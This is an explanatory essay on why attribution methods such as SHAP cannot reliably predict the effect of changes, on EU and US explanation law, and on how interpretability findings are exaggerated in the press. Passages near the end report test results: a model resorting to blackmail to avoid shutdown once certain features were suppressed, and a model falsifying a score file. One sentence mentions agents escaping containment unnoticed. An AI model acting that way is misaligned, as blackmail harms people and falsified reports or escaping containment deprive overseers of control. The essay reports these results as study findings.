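Applicants often want to know what would have changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably tell them. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its function stood alone.

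Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. They sound like virtues, and people often consider such methods more reliable because of them.

Take two models that use only income, with a baseline income of 30 and an applicant whose income is 50.

| Income (thousands of euros) | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 50 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
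| 55 | 65 | 55 |

Completeness requires that income get 60 − 40 = 20 points under both models. But a €5,000 rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Nobody can tell from the 20 points which model the bank is using.

The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. The baseline must include some cases outside the range of changes, as 30 lies outside a range of 45 to 55. The model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

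Now take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides whether a rise would help. Let its sensitivity be the lowest chance that it recognises a model in which the rise helps, and its specificity the lowest chance that it recognises one in which the rise hurts. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "it helps" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule can make the two add up to more than 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether an input matters at all, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite cancer trial researchers who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

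These are worst cases, and no adversary chose the bank's model, but the team's experiments give some evidence that the problem also arises in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other methods that rely only on the model's behaviour near the applicant's data sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The results on tables matter more here, because the image tests treated each pixel as a separate input and few people want to know about a single pixel.

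The attributions are still true despite the theorem, because income accounts for 20 points in both models, relative to the baseline. The bank can also still answer the applicant's question in several ways. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. If the change is small enough, the gradient is reliable. Otherwise the bank can enter 55 instead of 50 and check the model's output.

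Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such repeated queries work if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 per cent of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could check every combination of pixels. A single run is enough to test one proposed change for one applicant.

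### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects (Article 15(1)(h)). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

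In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the result that had lost her the contract.

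The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court disagreed with an expert appointed by the Austrian court, who thought that CK should get the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and other people's scores so that she could check the calculation. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

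Two parts of the ruling bear directly on attribution. The words "actually applied" effectively require an explanation to be faithful, so a plausible list of reasons that doesn't match the model's calculation would fail. The phrase "equal weighting" shows how little a plausible phrase can explain. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. By the theorem, SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably answer that question for a flexible model, but a company can answer it by running the model again with the data changed.

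The company still chooses which changes to mention in such an answer. CK might have passed with a higher income, a different address, or some combination of smaller changes. The company could name only a change she can't make, even if she could make another.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. This helps the bank or employer directly, but the applicant only indirectly. An attribution can help with interpretation if the provider also states which variant of the method and which baseline it used. A 2026 amendment postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

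Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, sets out the other duty, which is owed to the person affected. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role in it and the decision's main elements. No attribution method can explain the system's role. A SHAP list shows how income affected a loan applicant's score, but not whether a loan officer could have overruled it. Most diagnostic software falls under Annex I, so a patient usually has no right to an explanation under this article.

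It is less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The amendment didn't postpone it, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended Act also exempts systems on the market before then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. An applicant a bank rejects today would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

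### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

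The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to give a rejected applicant. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed. The two methods can produce different main reasons for the same applicant.

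| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Payment history | 10 | 22 | 21 |

Compared with all applicants, this person is 15 points short on income and 12 on payment history, so the notice would list income first. Compared with those who just passed, the person is 5 points short on income and 11 on payment history, so the notice would list payment history first. Both notices would be lawful, but the second is probably more useful to someone who wants to pass next time.

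These two comparisons are attributions with different baselines. In a scorecard, where the points for each factor add up, a factor's interventional Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average, which is the first comparison. Attribution therefore suits the American requirement better than the European one, because an American notice has to name what counted against the applicant relative to other people but doesn't have to predict what a change would do. Attribution suits the requirement less well for a neural network in which the effect of income depends on payment history, because some of the points then can't be assigned to either factor alone.

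### Readable models, tested models and reasons to contest

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on such explanations. An explanation added afterwards can't match the model in every case, she wrote, because it would then be equivalent to the model. If the explanation is right for 90 per cent of applicants, the other 10 per cent get false reasons. She recommended using models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts.

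A readable model would have settled the case of the copied column, because anyone could see that the copy wasn't in the formula. Readability can also expose mistakes in a model that tests well. In a pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, a readable model had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients had survived more often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Doctors who read the rule could see that it would be dangerous to send those patients home.

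Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones on tables of meaningful inputs. Most credit and hiring data are of this kind. Her argument is harder to extend to X-rays or free text. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) prefers readable models where they are feasible but accepts that nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of a large language model.

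Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a different conclusion about medicine in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to the shape of the heart's edge, an artefact of the exposure or something else. A doctor is likely to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The tests on randomised classifiers also showed that some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have hospitals test a system thoroughly on varied patients than demand an explanation for each patient. Erasmus and colleagues attribute a similar view to the philosopher Alex John London, because he points out that human decision makers are opaque too.

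Testing shows how often a system is right, but a person who challenges a decision wants to know whether that decision was wrong. If a credit model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, that doesn't help someone in the other 5 per cent. On this view, people need reasons they can contest, and a description of the mechanism would be of little use to them. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly. It held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and challenge the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

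An explanation can help someone contest a credit decision. If an applicant is told that a loan was refused because of an unpaid bill, they can prove that the bill was paid or belonged to someone else. Explanations are less useful in this way for an X-ray, because a patient can't dispute a patch of pixels and would gain more from a second doctor or another test. The explanation must also be faithful to the model. If the bill had no effect on the score, the applicant could prove that it was paid and still not get the loan.

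### Whether explanations change outcomes

Recent evidence about explanations in practice comes mostly from the people who produce them. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often discard them after generating them. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Attribution was the most common kind, used by 70.6 per cent, but those respondents named 16 different techniques. Ease of use and popularity were the most common reasons for choosing a method, and only 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research. Almost a quarter either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

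Most respondents still found the explanations worthwhile. 44.1 per cent said the explanations had helped significantly and 32.4 per cent said moderately, mainly with tasks such as finding bugs and understanding data. This is some evidence against the claim that explanations rarely influence anything, but the sample was small (34 people) and probably favourable, since the respondents had an interest in the subject. Moreover, the benefits they describe go to developers, and only three people (8.8 per cent) gave compliance with regulations as a goal.

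The same team had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77 per cent as proposing a new method and 11 per cent as including a study with users. In a small check, its classifications matched the researchers' own 88 per cent of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between them is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

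Studies that measured decisions give little support to the idea that explanations protect people from a bad model. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With added heat maps that should have made the bias visible, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

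That experiment tested professionals who had the patient's records in front of them. The legal rights exist for people like CK, and neither the survey nor the count of papers measures how they fare. A lender could find out by giving some rejected applicants a list of attributions and others a change to their application that it had tested on the model. It could then compare how many people in each group got a mistaken refusal reversed.

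## How findings are reported to non-specialists

Most people who hear about an interpretability result learn of it from a blog post, a video or a headline, and never see the experiment. In 2026, two findings reached an unusually wide audience. Anthropic announced the J-space on 6 July, and Cammarata published an essay on legible neurons in October. Journalists simplified both findings, but much of the strongest wording came from the researchers.

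### The J-space from paper to press

Gurnee and colleagues carefully define information as "consciously accessible" if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to control what it does. They take no position on how this relates to subjective experience. They don't claim that language models reproduce the whole architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain, and they call the J-lens "an imperfect tool". But in the same introduction, they promise "a window into a model's thought processes" and mention the model's "emotional reactions".

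Anthropic's blog post *A global workspace in language models* (2026) keeps the main disclaimer, that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. It also repeats that the lens is imperfect, but it leaves out most of the success rates and some of the experimental conditions.

| In the blog post | In the paper |
|---|---|
| Claude named the injected thought "lightning", and the same result held for many concepts | Claude named the injected concept in about 54 per cent of trials |
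| One swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency | Swaps of this kind worked 40 per cent of the time |
| The researchers tried "deleting the J-space entirely" | They removed the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words Claude was about to write |
| People can now distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from its automatic ones | The team can't predict which kind of processing a new task will need |

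The third row is a little unfair to the post, which later explains that the researchers removed the J-space's "most active contents". The fourth row is the most serious, because the post takes a distinction between tasks that the team has already tested and presents it as one that people could apply to any decision.

Anthropic went further in the accompanying video, saying, "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us," according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*. In the citrus experiment, Claude left out the fruit because it had been told to copy a sentence about something else, but "not telling us" suggests that Claude is holding something back.

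Axios was more careful than the video in telling readers, near the top of its article, that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. It also counted over 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper and noted that the company doesn't call its models conscious. The count is weak evidence of exaggeration, since the paper has to use the word to define access consciousness and to set the other kind aside. But readers who see the word that often may remember it better than its definition.

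Axios was less accurate about the J-space, which it described as "a separate area" that Claude uses to plan strategies. The J-space's directions lie in the same activations that carry the rest of the model's information.

Some later accounts dropped more qualifications. Anthropic had written that the lens lists the contents of the J-space at a given moment, but The State of AI's *Anthropic found a conscious access layer inside Claude* described the list as "the current contents of Claude's mind". Forrest and Caravello, two lawyers at the firm Paul, Weiss, phrased the title of their podcast episode as a question, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*. Other accounts were more careful. Hugging Face's *J-Space* stated that the work demonstrates neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

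### Publishing commentaries with the paper

Anthropic invited seven outside experts to comment and published their three commentaries alongside the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is Nanda's review, and another is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the study.

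Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". In their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so they describe what Anthropic swapped as "conscious contents". They judge that the J-space meets one of their two criteria for machine consciousness and shows early signs of meeting the other, self-monitoring. This is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's paper makes. They also urge caution about parallels with the human mind, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

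In people, information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the draft had not shown this for Claude, so Anthropic ran further analyses with ambiguous inputs. Early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation.

The commentators also proposed a test of deliberate control. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but not France, and was asked to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers suppressed the "France" direction in the early layers of the workspace, Claude could still name France when asked for the implied country. But when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often as it did without the suppression. This is good evidence that Claude uses the direction to hold back an obvious answer, and the paper might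 not have included it without the commentators.

In the third commentary, the consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** those representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effect it has.
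- **Workspace:** the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including a broadcast to specialised modules.

Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the first claim and only signs of the second. On the third, they point out that the paper offers no evidence of modules. They also see a problem with using the J-space's wide influence as evidence of a stream. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so one should expect them to have large effects inside the network, even if they have little else in common.

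They think the results justify modestly raising the probability that language models have experiences, though they remain highly uncertain. They also call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that mechanistic interpretability has so far found in language models. Readers could form opposite impressions depending on which statement a journalist quotes, even if the quotation is accurate.

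Publishing commentaries this way gave readers informed criticism at once instead of months later, and Nanda had already tried to reproduce some of the results. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and unlike a journal's editor, they could not reject the paper or insist on changes. Some also had a stake in the result. If the J-space findings hold up, they support Dehaene and Naccache's theory, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of their commentary.

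The main weakness is that few members of the public will read the commentaries. The blog post names the experts and links to their work but doesn't summarise their doubts. Someone who read only the post would learn that two founders of the theory had commented, but not that four specialists in AI consciousness were unsure whether Claude has a unified workspace.

### How a working hypothesis became a headline

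Cammarata calls his essay an informal "working hypothesis". Its title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, omits this qualification, and so does the line beneath it: "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters."

The best-known figure in Cammarata's essay is that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, so if the poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81 per cent of neurons. In a footnote, Cammarata warns that the share depends on the layer and on the threshold for weak activations. In small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He asks readers to treat any such score as "a broad pointer".

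A photo caption in IBTimes UK soon omitted Cammarata's qualifications. It reads, "most neurons are readable after a fresh Qwen3-32B audit", but he had called the audit preliminary and had counted poles rather than neurons. His phrase "has one main job" is also a narrower claim than "readable".

Landymore (2026) introduced the essay to readers of the website Futurism in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. The article's summary line reads "we can precisely map how they 'think'", but in the article itself Landymore is more cautious and makes clear that everything depends on whether Cammarata is right. Landymore also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay, that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history", and that industry leaders saw it as a possible way of "solving" alignment. The essay doesn't come close to supporting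 the hope of solving alignment, because it leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

The timing helps explain the excitement. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the essay followed a summer in which companies' AI agents broke out of containment, often without the companies noticing. People in the industry badly wanted better ways to oversee their systems.

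According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The headlines support his criticism. However, his own figure for how much researchers understand, less than 0.01 per cent, is just as easy to misuse. The summary doesn't include how he measured understanding, so readers can't interpret the figure.

Chris Potts, another of the essay's critics, wrote Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to answer people who think the field can't succeed. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far, and that the good news has limits and is not a full solution. MIT Technology Review published that acknowledgement under a headline about "the explosive claim that's upended the AI world".

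A footnote is a poor place for a condition that changes what a number means, because people who repeat the number rarely repeat the footnote. Cammarata could have written that, in preliminary checks of one model that counted mainly strong activations, about nine in ten poles seemed to have one main function. That wording would have been less striking but harder to shorten into something false.

### Mental words and what researchers measured

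Researchers and journalists describe networks with words for human mental life. For example, Joshua Batson of Anthropic told Scientific American that his team is building "tools to read the model's mind". Dehaene and Naccache also use the phrase "mind reading", but put it in quotation marks. The table lists six such expressions with the measurements they replace.

| Expression | Example | What researchers measured |
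|---|---|---|
| Thinks | "What Claude is thinking, but not telling us" | An activation lay along directions that, averaged over many texts, make Claude more likely to write certain words now or later |
| Knows | A scenario is artificial, "and it turns out Claude knows it" | "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readout before Claude had written anything |
| Plans | Claude "picks the rhyme word ahead of time" | Swapping "fight" for "light" at the start of the line changed its last two words |
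| Wants | A model's "malicious goal was evident in the J-space" | "Secretly" and "fraud" appeared on ordinary coding requests, but not in an unmodified model |
| Understands | "We can now understand most neurons" | About 90 per cent of poles in one model seemed to have one main job |
| Reads the mind | "Tools to read the model's mind" | A tool produced a ranked list of single tokens for each position and layer |

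The "knows" example comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant. It read that an executive was having an affair and planning to shut Claude down, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive. When the researchers switched off directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it sometimes did.

That result supports the claim that something connected with those words had been restraining the model, but it is weaker evidence of knowledge. Nanda considers the result confounded because the change may also have stopped Claude from writing that the emails look fake. He still expects part of the effect to be real, since Claude had refrained from blackmail even when it wrote down no suspicion.

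Words for intention need even more care. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". At the sentence where it decided to make the edit, the lens showed "realistic", which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that Claude meant the data to look plausible. The transcript alone shows that Claude falsified the scores, but its aim is inferred from the lens output. "Manipulation" might only describe what was happening in the text. Researchers could test this by having Claude read a transcript of someone else falsifying scores and checking whether the same word appears.

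Headlines sometimes take mental terms from the experiment itself. Transformer's headline *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* refers to Anthropic's 2025 study of introspection, in which researchers first told the models that "thoughts" could be injected into their minds. The researchers then tested 50 concepts, injecting nothing on half the trials as a control. The headline omits that even Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, identified injected concepts only about 20 per cent of the time.

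Such words can also affect whom people blame. Gebru and Bender, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that talk of a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from a product's maker to the product. They regard the year's hacking incidents as failures of security. Whether or not they are right about the incidents, a sentence like "Claude wanted a better score" draws attention away from the people who set the task, trained the model and gave it permission to edit the file.

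### The case for mental words

People usually defend words like "believes" and "wants" because they are short and everyone understands them. A better defence is that they sometimes help people predict what a network will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are entitled to describe a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so lets them reliably predict its behaviour.

By that standard, some of Anthropic's language is justified. If Claude is "thinking of" soccer when asked to choose a sport, then replacing the soccer direction with the rugby one should make it answer "rugby", and it does. If the soccer direction only recorded the choice without affecting it, the answer would have stayed the same.

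Gurnee and colleagues tested a less obvious prediction. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say about its decisions should change the decisions. They trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, not on how to behave in the task. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, even without interruptions. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had begun to appear in the readout, and removing the representations of these words undid most of the improvement. Nanda is impressed by the technique but thinks other theories of how language models work could also have suggested it.

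The same vocabulary can also lead readers to wrong predictions. After a swap that made Claude name French as the language of a Spanish passage, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, which a person who believed the passage was French would not do. A reader told that "Claude believes the passage is French" would correctly predict its answer to a question about the language but wrongly predict its next sentence. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) features the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who holds that AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do. Readers who see such words applied to AI will draw the conclusions they would draw about a person, and the Spanish example shows that only some of those conclusions hold.

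A writer can use a word like "plans" if they also describe the test that supports it. For example, "Claude plans its rhymes" is acceptable if the next sentence explains that changing the rhyme early also changed the words before it.

### How explanations affect the people who read them

Psychologists have long known that the form of an explanation can persuade people when its content doesn't. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, experimenters asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When an experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if told the experimenter was in a rush, and 93 per cent if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the experimenter had twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason, so people seem to pay more attention when more is at stake.

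In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect with software. They divided 30 people into three groups to use a program that recommended meals. One group got no explanations, one got empty explanations and one got real ones. People trusted the program about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, this result is only suggestive.

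Brain language may be especially persuasive. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues had people rate how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings, from −3 to +3. Among people with no training in neuroscience, bad explanations averaged −0.73. Adding irrelevant information about the brain raised the average to +0.16. Experts did not find the explanations more satisfying with the added information. The neuroscience in the J-space paper is relevant, but a lay reader can't easily tell relevant neuroscience from irrelevant neuroscience.

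More recent experiments measure whether people follow an AI system's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with language models in an experiment with 308 people. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

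Explanations can help if they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. They followed wrong advice less when the maze was hard and the explanation made mistakes easy to spot. A lens readout doesn't help lay readers in this way, because they can't check a word like "manipulation" against Claude's activations.

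It is less clear whether mental words alone increase trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in humanlike terms and some not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike terms. But trusting a product is different from believing a scientific claim about it. A more direct test would tell one group "Claude knows when it is being tested" and give another the facts about "fake" and "fictional", then ask both to predict what Claude would do in situations researchers have already tried.

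### Rewriting one sentence

One of the headings in Anthropic's blog post is "Claude thinks in its J-space". The sentence leaves out what the researchers changed, what Claude did differently, which questions they used and what they compared the result with. The paper contains all four, so the heading could have introduced this sentence:

"We tested Claude on 90 questions with one unspoken step. Replacing the J-lens direction for that step changed Claude's answer as predicted 60 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when we kept the J-space part of the representation fixed and replaced the rest."
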